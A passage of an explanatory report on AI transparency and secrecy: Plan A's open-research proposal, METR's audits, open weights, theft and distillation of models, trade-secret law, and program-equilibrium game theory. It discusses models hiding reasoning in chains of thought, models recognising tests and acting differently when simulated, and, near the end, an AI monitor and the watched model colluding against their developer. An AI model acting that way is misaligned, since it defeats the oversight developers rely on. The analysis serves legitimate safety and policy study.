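The missing 1.5 percent would let a country with 10 million H100s hide 150,000 of them, enough to complete a run of 10^26 operations in 19 days at the working rate used earlier. The project nevertheless calculates that a secret effort of this kind would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage, which is one reason Plan A aims to finish its safety work within a decade or two.

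### Questions that outsiders do not think to ask

In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, a METR staff member who worked on its risk report on four AI companies argued for open research. METR had to plan its argument about risk before it wrote its questions, because each question needed an obvious connection to models acting against their developers. It could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that people cannot read, but it could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail, even though that might have raised concerns that nobody at METR had thought of. A friend of the writer compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the staff whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

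The answers also went through the companies' lawyers and communications staff, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss them. When METR could talk to more people, those people raised many new considerations. If the research had been public, they could have contributed from the first day, and nobody would have had to guess in advance which facts would matter.

The author also expects open research to make rules much easier to enforce. Many AI companies say they intend not to put "too much training pressure" on their models' chains of thought, since a model might learn to write reasoning that looks good and hide the rest. To check this today, an outside assessor would need a precise definition of "too much" and permission to see the records. With open research, anyone could look at the training code, including competitors, who know best what to look for and have a motive to find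 violations. People might still disagree about how much pressure is too much, but they would have the same facts. A company that wanted to cheat would also struggle to predict what thousands of strangers might look for in its logs.

The same author acknowledges that governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up enormously valuable intellectual property, and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The author therefore thinks the world will most likely have to settle for a more limited system based on outside auditors, which METR is trying to build.

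### Bostrom's case for partial openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had looked at the same trade-off in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thought openness spreads useful technology more widely and makes it less likely that a small group will keep the gains from AI to itself. But he worried about what would happen as developers came close to building superintelligence.

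A developer that is a year ahead of its rivals can spend six months checking that its system is safe and still finish first. If its rivals have all its latest methods, they may be only a month behind and would overtake it during a six-month delay. Openness about code and scientific results could therefore push all developers to take more risks. Bostrom favoured partial openness, which would let outsiders help with a project's safety work and monitor its goals and plans.

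Plan A deals with this problem by having governments limit how fast anyone may develop AI, so that no developer needs a lead to be careful. Total transparency is much harder to defend without that limit. If American companies published everything while the race continued, they would create the close contest that Bostrom feared. The same contest could return if the agreement collapsed in its tenth year. Even if the two governments destroyed the chips built since the agreement began, they could not take back ten years of published algorithms.

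### What open weights reveal

Some developers already publish the weights of their models, which is nearly the reverse of what Plan A proposes. Outsiders can then run, retrain and study a model without the developer's permission. They can also see the model's design from the files, including the number of layers and how they connect.

The weights reveal much less about how the developer made the model. Nobody can extract a list of the training documents, the scoring rules or the failed attempts from them. Researchers can sometimes get a model to repeat passages it memorised, but this recovers only fragments of the data. When DeepSeek released the weights of R1 in January 2025, it also published a paper on its method but not the training data, and engineers at Hugging Face started a project to reconstruct the missing parts. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, also publishes the training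 data, code and intermediate checkpoints for its OLMo models.

This matters if a developer has secretly trained a model to favour a particular company or politician. An auditor who has only the weights must find a situation in which the model shows its loyalty, and such situations may be very rare. An auditor with the training records could search them for the examples that taught the model that loyalty. Open weights are better for testing what a model can do under unusual conditions, since the tester can change anything. But the developer can't recall the weights if someone later finds a dangerous ability. Plan A would ban new open-weight models at advanced levels, though the project has said the plan would also work without the ban.

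### Whether open research would help dangerous users

Published algorithms would reach terrorists and secret military programmes as well as safety researchers. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* compares total transparency with two more cautious arrangements. In the first, researchers would work inside a guarded site, and the public would see only redacted reports from auditors. In the second, neither the researchers nor the auditors could leave the site or send information out. The project, which admits it has no expertise in security, guesses that about 67 percent of progress in algorithms would leak under total transparency, 47 percent under the first arrangement and 14 percent under the second.

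If these guesses are about right, much of the damage would happen anyway, because researchers who go home at night can remember ideas and pass them on. The project also worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects, and thinks public criticism would improve regulation. Its plan would reduce what can leak by having most improvement come from larger training runs and by steering companies towards advances that do not spread easily, such as methods that only work at a very large scale.

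In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader objected that somebody would probably discover and publish a method efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, after which controls on large data centres would no longer help. The reader wanted legal limits on sharing such research, like those on nuclear weapons. A defender of the plan answered that such limits would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another reader asked what would stop the American and Chinese governments from secretly using a discovery that only they knew about.

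*Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, calls transparency a great goal as long as governments can suppress secret projects, but its author had become more nervous about whether they can. The case that they can depends on guesses about how much computing power a secret project would need. AI 2040's reply is more convincing about states than about small groups. A major power could probably steal many of the algorithms from a guarded site, so it would learn less from their publication. A criminal gang would gain much more. For now it would lack the chips to use most of the algorithms, but each improvement in efficiency would weaken that protection.

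### Whether companies would still do the research

A company that has to share a discovery at once has less reason to pay for the research. Séb Krier, a critic of Plan A, described its measures as "expropriations and forced IP diffusion". *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* agrees that the plan would significantly decrease AI companies' profits.

The project partly intends the weaker rewards. Many researchers want to keep chains of thought readable, but each company has a reason to explore designs that reason in unreadable numbers, because a rival might do so first. The four companies in METR's pilot all said that they did not use such designs. Under total transparency, each could see whether a rival was seriously trying to develop one, and a company that succeeded could not keep the advantage for itself. With private audits, a company that had invested in such a design would have a reason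 to persuade the government that the design was safe.

Some rewards would remain. A company with a large data centre could use a new method before its competitors adapted to it, and companies would still compete to offer better products. The plan would therefore weaken the race without ending it. Its supporters want slower progress, so a fall in research spending bothers them less than it would bother someone who mainly fears that useful AI will arrive too late.

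Safety research could suffer too. The project concedes that a company might avoid studying its models' bad behaviour if it had to publish every embarrassing result, and might try to look safe instead. Outsiders could buy computing time and run some of the tests themselves. The project also expects opposition from the leading companies, because the plan would help their competitors catch up, and from much of the US executive branch, because it would give information to a geopolitical rival.

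### Whether competitors may legally share it

Antitrust law limits what competing companies may agree to do. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and European law has a similar rule. Sharing research is often legal, but swapping plans for prices or future products is much riskier. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 requires American courts to weigh the benefits of a joint research project against the harm to competition. If the partners notify the government of their project, the act also limits the damages they may have to pay.

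Plan A's supporters like open research because it would give companies less reason to race, but a competition authority could object to it for the same reason. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, partly by agreeing to share their pollution-control patents without royalties. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI companies that agreed to share their methods and avoid a dangerous one would have a better motive, but a court might not accept that motive as a defense.

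The legal problem is much smaller if governments order the companies to publish, as they would under Plan A. Congress could write an exemption into the same law, and research open to everyone is less likely to look like a private deal between competitors. Companies that wanted to start earlier would need legal advice and perhaps the authorities' approval. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. If that first law required open research, American companies would have to publish their methods before Chinese companies were required to.

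## The view that secrecy is safer

If American companies had to publish their methods before Chinese ones did, Chinese developers and anyone else with enough chips could use those methods at once. People who think secrecy is safer would rather the laboratories became more secretive. OpenAI moved that way in March 2023, when it left the model's size, training method and compute out of its report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that it had been wrong to share its research so openly, though he said competition was still a more pressing reason than safety for withholding the details.

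Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, called for much tighter security. After interviewing more than 100 specialists, they concluded that every American frontier laboratory is "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party). They want the United States to start building secure facilities now, in case the government decides to launch a national project to develop superintelligence.

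Harris and Harris want to keep information about advanced AI from Beijing but share it with Washington. They complain that American officials know too little about the most advanced models, and a former researcher told them that laboratories were cracking down on technical staff they suspected of talking to the government. Most people who favour secrecy likewise want to keep particular facts from particular people, and they have four main reasons.

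### Details that help attackers

Bostrom calls the risk of harm from spreading true information an information hazard. Suppose a tester finds a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent. If the tester publishes the prompt, any reader can use it until the developer fixes the model. If the tester reports only that the safeguard failed, readers still learn something important about the developer, while an attacker learns only that such a prompt exists.

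Researchers who find a security flaw in software usually tell the company privately and publish after it has had time to fix it, often 90 days. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that this practice may not carry over to AI. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because they can fix it, but some harms from AI may have no quick fix.

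Training methods can be hazardous too. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) pointed to techniques that improve a model after its main training, such as fine-tuning and better prompting. These are cheap, so a small group that could not train a frontier model might use them to draw dangerous abilities from a published model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues took no position on which methods developers should share, and noted that many also have beneficial uses.

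The argument for secrecy is strong for instructions that could help someone cause harm, but much weaker for a test's conclusions. A company can announce that its model gives real help with biological weapons without publishing the instructions. Secrecy can also leave defenders exposed, since a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards may work on a competitor's model. The tester in the example should probably tell other developers in confidence, then publish the details once those developers have fixed the problem, if they can fix it.

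### Theft and espionage

Secrets can also leak through an inspector's account, laptop or memory. RAND first studied this problem for model weights. In 2024, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five levels of security. Irregular, a company whose chief executive worked on the study, counts 38 distinct ways to attack in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. According to the talk *Security*, the first level stops only amateurs, the third deals with criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders, and the fifth is for a developer that a state has made a priority target.

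Methods are harder to guard than weights because they do not sit in one file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found 44 ways to steal them. Some of the most valuable ideas fit into a few sentences and could leak through an overheard phone call. The 20 experts they consulted thought even the least capable attackers could plausibly exploit people and careless procedures. A thief can run a model immediately from stolen weights, but needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use a stolen method. The thief can then apply that method to every later model.

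The study's main remedy is to divide information so that few people know all of it. How many people know a secret affects how much risk an evaluator adds. Suppose everyone who knows it has an independent 0.1 percent chance of leaking it in a year. If 1,000 employees know it, the chance of a leak is 63.2 percent, and six evaluators raise it only to 63.5 percent. If just 20 employees know it, the same six raise the chance from 2.0 to 2.6 percent. These numbers are invented, but an evaluator probably adds little risk for a company that guards its secrets loosely, and rather more for one that guards them well. The equipment evaluators use also affects the risk, which is a good reason for Anthropic to give METR's staff company hardware.

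The best-documented theft involved an employee. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied more than 2,000 pages to a personal account, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China* (2026). Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that the files described the hardware and software of Google's data centres for training AI. Prosecutors said an intern used Ding's identification card to make him appear to be at the office while he was promoting his own company in China.

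In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. He later sentenced Ding to just under a year in prison for the theft, and Ding is appealing. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Supporters of secrecy can fairly ask what a more competent spy could take, since Ding was able to copy files for about a year.

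Outsiders have also gained access through suppliers. In April 2026 a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors helped a small group reach Claude Mythos, a model the company had restricted because of its hacking ability. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, the group had learned from a breach at another company how Anthropic named its earlier models, and used this to guess the model's online location. In October, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) relayed a report that AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software.

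The naming scheme is a good example for supporters of secrecy, because few people would have thought it worth protecting. But none of these intruders was an inspector, and a company that turned away every evaluator could still be breached through its employees and suppliers.

The strictest protection would also change how researchers work. At RAND's two highest levels for protecting methods, a company might need isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on its researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some of this may be impossible without government help. They think an ordinary company could reach the first three levels, so a developer could improve its security considerably before having to choose between protection from theft and outside scrutiny.

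### How a competitor can copy a model through its answers

A competitor can learn from a model without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, saves the answers and trains a weaker model to write similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, and a competitor can do it through customer accounts.

A chain of thought is especially useful for copying a model. A student model learns little about how to solve difficult mathematics problems from the answer "17", but it can learn from every step if the first model shows forty lines of working. The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI* reports that the copiers mostly want this text, because teaching a model to reason well takes difficult training and a lot of data. In 2024, OpenAI hid the raw chains of thought of its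 o1 model and showed users a summary, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of copying Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which might not look strange for a busy customer. Anthropic saw the pattern when it compared accounts and found thousands of similar prompts aimed at the same abilities.

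The American government took up the accusation in April. Eadicicco's *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in ‘industrial-scale’ campaign* (2026) reported a memo in which Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, blamed groups mainly based in China. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six developers: the three Anthropic had accused, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' strategy and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also said Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, whose weights it then released.

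China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless. According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state newspaper Global Times, the ministry said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation and that Washington was applying a double standard. The newspaper added that the advisory offered no evidence. Anthropic had described some of its evidence, including account details that it said matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but outsiders cannot check the underlying records.

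The advisory also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, seven months after R1 came out. Later versions of DeepSeek's models might explain some of this discrepancy. It is a reason to treat the advisory's details cautiously, but it does not undermine Anthropic's separate account.

Hiding a model's raw reasoning makes the model harder to copy but doesn't prevent copying. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Martindale (2026) noted in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that copiers can also buy other people's conversations with a model, which is harder to stop than a direct attack.

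The defences can hinder honest outsiders. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the agencies advise companies to look for accounts that run day and night or reach their limits soon after opening. Companies can then show suspects less reasoning, or quietly switch them to a weaker model. An independent researcher running thousands of automated safety tests could look much like these suspects, and might publish results about the weaker model without knowing it.

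Distillation is therefore a good reason to hide raw reasoning from anonymous customers, but a poor reason to hide it from evaluators whose identity the company knows. METR read raw reasoning at all four companies in its pilot. Distillation is barely relevant to safety frameworks, incident reports or compute figures, because nobody can train a model to reason by copying a description of safeguards.

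### The fear of losing a national lead

President Trump summarized the national argument in September 2026, when he said that a country in the lead does not open its technology to its rival. That month his Treasury secretary, Bessent, told an audience that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", according to Chen and Li. Help Net Security reported that Nick Andersen, acting director of the cybersecurity agency CISA, warned that distillation threatened to close the gap between American companies and their competitors.

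According to RAND's figures, better methods halved the compute language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a rival that obtained a year's worth of improvements could do with 100,000 chips what would otherwise have taken about 280,000, and export controls on chips would lose much of their effect.

Beijing has not offered to slow down either. Its Commerce Ministry accused Washington of seeking a monopoly over computing power and threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation to justify suppressing Chinese companies. Supporters of secrecy conclude that American openness would help a competitor that has promised nothing in return. A Chinese official could make the same argument, which raises the question of whether two rivals who both reason this way become safer.

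Harris and Harris think the United States has no lead to lose until it secures its laboratories, because China can steal what it wants. American intelligence agencies do not spy on American companies, so Beijing may at times know more about OpenAI's latest advances than Washington does. If they are right, the case for secrecy is weaker, because ordinary corporate secrecy works best against regulators and the public, who obey the law. But their evidence comes largely from unnamed insiders, and readers cannot tell how much China has taken.

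Protecting a lead can also shut out friendly inspectors. Chen and Li relay a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to give its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release. Some British officials feared that American companies were following their government's protectionism. The institute is part of an allied government and had tested frontier models before, so excluding it removes a skilled check on the model and adds fairly little secrecy.

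### What trade-secret law protects

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it and cannot easily discover it. Code, designs and methods can all qualify, and so can the results of failed experiments that would save a competitor time. The owner does not have to register the information, and the protection lasts as long as it stays secret. European law uses a similar definition.

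The act forbids taking a secret by theft, bribery, misrepresentation or espionage, and using one in breach of a duty to keep it confidential. It allows competitors to discover the same thing independently or to work it out from a product they obtained lawfully. Distillation doesn't fall clearly into either category. Someone who opens accounts under false names is arguably using misrepresentation, but they are collecting answers that the company sends to its customers. Anthropic itself complained that the copiers had broken its terms of service and regional restrictions.

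Publishing a trade secret destroys it, so transparency laws make exceptions. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. The EU AI Act lets developers protect them in the documents they give to customers and in their public summaries of training data. Developers cannot use this exception to refuse the Commission information, but the Commission must keep what it receives confidential.

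These exceptions suit a training recipe better than a failed safety test, because a competitor could use the recipe, while hiding the failed test mainly protects the company's reputation. A company might still argue that the test result reveals how its model works, and the public cannot judge that claim without seeing the result. Federal law gives employees one way around this problem by allowing them to disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law.

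### Which facts to keep closed

Most writers on both sides would keep three things from the public:

- the weights of the most advanced models, which even Plan A would not publish
- the details of a working exploit, at least until developers have fixed it
- test results that would help someone make a weapon

Developers who release open weights disagree about the first, though usually for models behind the frontier. Three other kinds of information remain in dispute.

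| Information | Reason to close it | Reason to open it |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Competitors can use them in every later model | They may show why a model learned to deceive |
| Compute | It reveals the scale of a project and the developer's plans | Laws and treaties use it to decide which projects to check |
| Internal deployment | It may show attackers which systems AI agents can reach | A model can do harm before its public release |

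Compute seems the easiest of these to disclose, because rivals would learn little from the total about how to build the model, and outsiders can often estimate it from a company's data centres. For internal deployment, a company could publish what kinds of work its models do and disclose their exact permissions only to a regulator or evaluator. Training methods are harder to disclose, because an account detailed enough to show whether a developer had taught its model to hide its reasoning might also be detailed enough for a competitor to copy.

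## The view that AI systems should be able to inspect each other

Secrecy hides a developer's methods from people who would copy them, but it also prevents other AI systems from finding out what the developer's model will do. The Center on Long-Term Risk's question about transparency was mainly about this second effect. If powerful AI systems come to negotiate for companies and governments, and perhaps threaten each other, they may need a way to make their promises believable.

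A person can back a promise with a contract or a good record, but nobody can read their mind to see what they have decided. Software may be different, because a program's code determines what it does and its owner can show the code to the other side in advance. If the owner can't swap the program afterwards, the other side can check the promise by reading the code.

### Why an ordinary promise fails

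The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game played once in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the first player's points, then the second's.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second player cooperates, the first gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the second defects, the first gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, and the second player can reason the same way, so both defect and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

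*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that a conditional commitment, a promise to cooperate only if the other player does, is enough to overcome the dilemma. The other player would have to be able to check this commitment. An unconditional promise to cooperate would not help, even if it were unbreakable, because the other player could defect and take 5. But if both players make the conditional promise, each one's choice depends on the other's, and it isn't obvious what either will do.

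### Tennenholtz's program equilibrium

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz avoided this circularity by having the players submit programs that receive each other's code and then choose. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes his solution as a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a program equilibrium.

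He also proved, much more generally, that programs can support any outcome the players could reach by choosing independently, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can always secure 1 by defecting. So there is also an equilibrium in which the first player always cooperates and the second defects half the time, which gives them average payoffs of 1.5 and 4. Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium too. Reading each other's code makes good outcomes possible, but the players still have to agree on one.

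The program is also very brittle. If one company's programmer adds a space, the texts no longer match and both programs defect. Two companies that independently wrote the same rule in different words would get 1 each.

### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues in 2014, and Critch, Dennis and Russell in 2022, studied programs that search for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that another program will cooperate with them. Such a program cooperates if it finds a proof and defects if it doesn't, so the other program's code doesn't have to be worded in a particular way.

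When this program meets a copy of itself, each seems to be waiting for the other. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 resolves this:

1. Let P be the statement that the program cooperates with its copy.
2. If a short enough proof of P exists, the program will find it and cooperate. So if P has such a proof, P is true.
3. The program's proof system can itself establish this from the code.
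4. Löb's theorem says that a system able to prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.
5. A proof of P therefore exists. If the limit on length is high enough, both copies find it and cooperate.

Nobody can exploit a program that cooperates only when it has a proof that the other side will cooperate, as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

A program's default action when it finds no proof matters a great deal. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) settled what happens when a cautious program, which defects unless it can prove that the other will cooperate, meets a trusting one, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. The two programs are identical except that the actions are swapped, so they must make opposite choices. The cautious program never cooperates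 with a defector, so it defects and gets 5, while the trusting one cooperates and gets 0.

### Cooperation by simulation

Caspar Oesterheld proposed a simpler program in 2019. With a small probability e, it cooperates at once. Otherwise, it runs the other program and copies the result.

Suppose both players use Oesterheld's program with e = 0.05. The first program will probably simulate the second, which will probably simulate the first, and so on. Each step has a 5 percent chance of ending the chain, so the chain ends after 1/0.05 = 20 steps on average, and fewer than 1 percent of chains go past 100. The last program cooperates, and each earlier program copies the one it simulated, so the first program cooperates too. Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program cooperates only 5 percent of the time. The defector gets 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 on average, compared with the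 3 it could have had from mutual cooperation.

This method works even on a program that nobody understands, since it only has to run the program. But with three players, if each program simulates both of the others, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, and the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solved this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which determine in advance how deep the simulations go. They also proved that without shared random numbers, simulation cannot produce every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem.

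The simulated program must not be able to tell that it is being simulated, because it could then cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game. Apollo Research's warning that models may recognise tests applies here too.

### Revealing a secret only to a peaceful counterpart

In all these games the players know what is at stake for both sides. Real rivals often have secrets, like the Japanese war plans in Fearon's example, and revealing them can be dangerous. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends the theory to players with such secrets.

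In their example, two countries dispute a territory, and the first doesn't know whether the second has a strong army or a weak one. The second also has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors assessing its army would find out which. The first country would gain 10 by attacking the right place and lose 15 by attacking the wrong one. If it has to guess, its expected payoff is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 15 = −2.5, so it doesn't attack. Once it knows where the weak point is, it can attack there and gain 10.

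The second country therefore has a reason to keep the inspectors out, even if its army is strong. If the first country thinks the army is probably weak, it makes a low offer. A second country with a strong army then goes to war, even though it could have proved its strength by letting the inspectors in.

DiGiovanni and Clifton let each side submit a device that reads the other side's device before revealing anything. The first country's device would commit that country to dividing the territory according to true strength and leaving the weak point alone. The second country's device would admit the inspectors only if it found that commitment. Otherwise, it would keep its secret and switch to a punishment.

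They proved that such devices can support any achievable outcome in which each side expects to do at least as well as it could while being punished. This includes settlements that waste nothing on fighting. Without verified disclosure, a settlement must also give each side a reason to report its strength honestly, which can rule out efficient deals. In their first version, each device has to recognise the exact device it faces, as in Tennenholtz's solution. Their second version uses programs based on Oesterheld's and only approximates the result, since a side might still gain a very small amount by switching.

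The result depends on the first country being unable to use what it learns in any other way. *Conditional Recall* (2025) treats this as a basic problem in sharing private information, because people cannot credibly promise not to exploit what they learn. A confidentiality agreement helps only if somebody monitors it and can go to court. Software might do better if it could examine the secret in isolation, report only the settlement and delete everything else. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe commitment and transparency of this kind as "inaccessible to current systems" and present their theorem as an upper limit on what cooperation could achieve.

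### When the commitment is a threat

A system that can make its promises believable can also make its threats believable. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, they crash and get −10 each.

In a game of chicken, a driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. The other driver then does best to swerve and lose 1, rather than crash and lose 10. Throwing out the wheel only works if the other driver sees it, so visibility gives both drivers a reason to do it first. If they do it at the same moment, they crash. In 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo called this kind of contest a commitment race. AI systems might race much faster than people if they could rewrite their own rules or build successors with fixed rules.

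Visibility that comes early enough can also prevent the crash. A state that closely monitors its rival might discover that the rival is building a weapon designed to retaliate automatically, and could negotiate before the threat became irreversible. A single look at the finished system would mostly reward whoever had committed first, so continuous access to the rival's development would be much safer.

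A program that can read its opponent's text may even do worse than one that can't. If it always chooses the best reply, it will swerve for a program that always drives ahead, so designers have a reason to submit the program that always drives ahead. Tennenholtz's method prevents this with a program that swerves if the other program's text matches its own and drives ahead if it doesn't. When both players use this program, they get 0 each, and a player who switches to another gets −1 at best. But an extra space in one copy makes the texts differ, so both programs drive ahead and crash. Each player loses 10 points from this mistake, compared with 2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, so programs that deal with threats need a much more reliable way to recognise each other.

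Human societies limit which commitments people can make. Courts enforce a contract to deliver goods, but they will not usually jail someone for failing to carry out a threat. Designers of AI systems might look for a similar limit, under which a system could prove that it would keep a settlement but not that it would carry out a threat. The line would be hard to draw, because even the friendly programs above rely on a threat to defect.

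### What happened when programs and models read each other

People tried letting programs inspect each other before language models could take part. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code before playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. Analysing the code was so unreliable that the top programs ignored it. The organisers of a later tournament instead gave programs a safe way to simulate their opponents.

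*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) first tested whether language models could read such programs. The researchers asked each model whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, it was still right 84.2 percent of the time, so it was not just relying on names like "tit for tat". A weaker model, Mistral Small, improved from 40.2 to 79.7 percent on the original code when instructed to reason step by step. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

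They then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. They told one type of agent only to maximise its score, a cooperative type to do so without deceiving or exploiting its opponent, and a deceptive type to mislead when that was to its advantage. In each of ten stages, the agents wrote programs that played ten rounds, and each agent could read its opponent's previous program before writing its next one. The researchers repeated each pairing ten times.

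The agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players collect coins on a grid and lose 2 points when the opponent takes a coin of their colour. All types generally did best against cooperative agents, which the other two types exploited only moderately. Only the deceptive agents often wrote programs mainly to mislead the opponent, yet they did not do much better than their opponents.

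Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the scores to simulate a population in which successful types become more common. In the Coin Game, the agents that simply maximised their scores took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could settle on either cooperative or deceptive agents, depending on its initial mix of agents.

These results are encouraging about models' ability to read code, but they are weaker evidence on whether reading it makes models cooperate. Programs examined each other's code much less after the first stage. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents soon settled on variants of tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move and can sustain cooperation between players who never see each other's code. The experiment also used only two players at a time, and Kimi K2's training data probably included discussions of these strategies.

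Later results are mixed. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also uses language models as approximate interpreters of each other's programs. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity can lead models to cooperate. But *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* cites a 2026 benchmark in which models that were better at reasoning defected more readily in games played only once. Developers therefore shouldn't assume that smarter systems will cooperate without a mechanism that makes cooperation worthwhile.

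### How much a system must be able to see

Real systems will rarely see all of each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues simulated programs that had only partial information about their opponents. They used eight simple programs, not language models, and measured transparency from 0, where a program has no information about which opponent it faces, to 1, where the opponent is fully identified. A program cooperated only if its information made it likely enough that the opponent was one it would choose to cooperate with.

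Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. When programs had to be 80 percent confident and their hints concerned the opponent's behaviour, there was no cooperative equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47, but there was one at 0.48, and every simulated population reached it. When programs needed only 50 percent confidence, a transparency of 0.14 was enough. When they had to be certain, cooperation required full transparency. The exact numbers depend on the eight programs, but the results suggest that a small increase in transparency can sometimes greatly increase cooperation.

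Duclaux and colleagues intend this partly as a warning. Some safety methods use one AI system to watch another and report misbehaviour. If both systems would prefer that neither reports, but each is tempted to report the other, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma where "cooperation" means colluding against their developer. Being able to inspect each other could make that collusion stable. A few of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ended their own runs to obtain information for others, which gives some reason to worry, but nobody has shown that they did this because they could predict each other's behaviour.

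A developer might therefore want the other side's negotiator to be able to read its AI negotiator, but not want the system that supervises its negotiator to be able to do so. The supervisor could still read everything. This would be hard to maintain if one model did both jobs, because each copy would already know a lot about the other.

### Identifiers, records and readable rules

Three practical measures could give AI systems some of this visibility.

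Alan Chan and colleagues proposed agent identifiers in 2024 as one way to make AI agents more visible. An agent would carry a credential naming, for example, its developer, its underlying model and the person or company responsible for it. Before making a deal, another agent could check the credential and look up whether its holder had broken earlier deals. Identifiers would help most with repeated dealings, where a bad reputation has consequences, and would give an injured party somebody to sue.

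An identifier is much weaker evidence in a one-off deal. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other sees, then reading each other's programs leaves the stable outcomes the same as in the ordinary game. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, both players therefore defect. An operator who can rewrite an agent's private instructions while keeping the same identifier can make this kind of hidden change. To prevent this, the identifier would have to cover everything that can alter the agent's decision, including its instructions, tools and memory.

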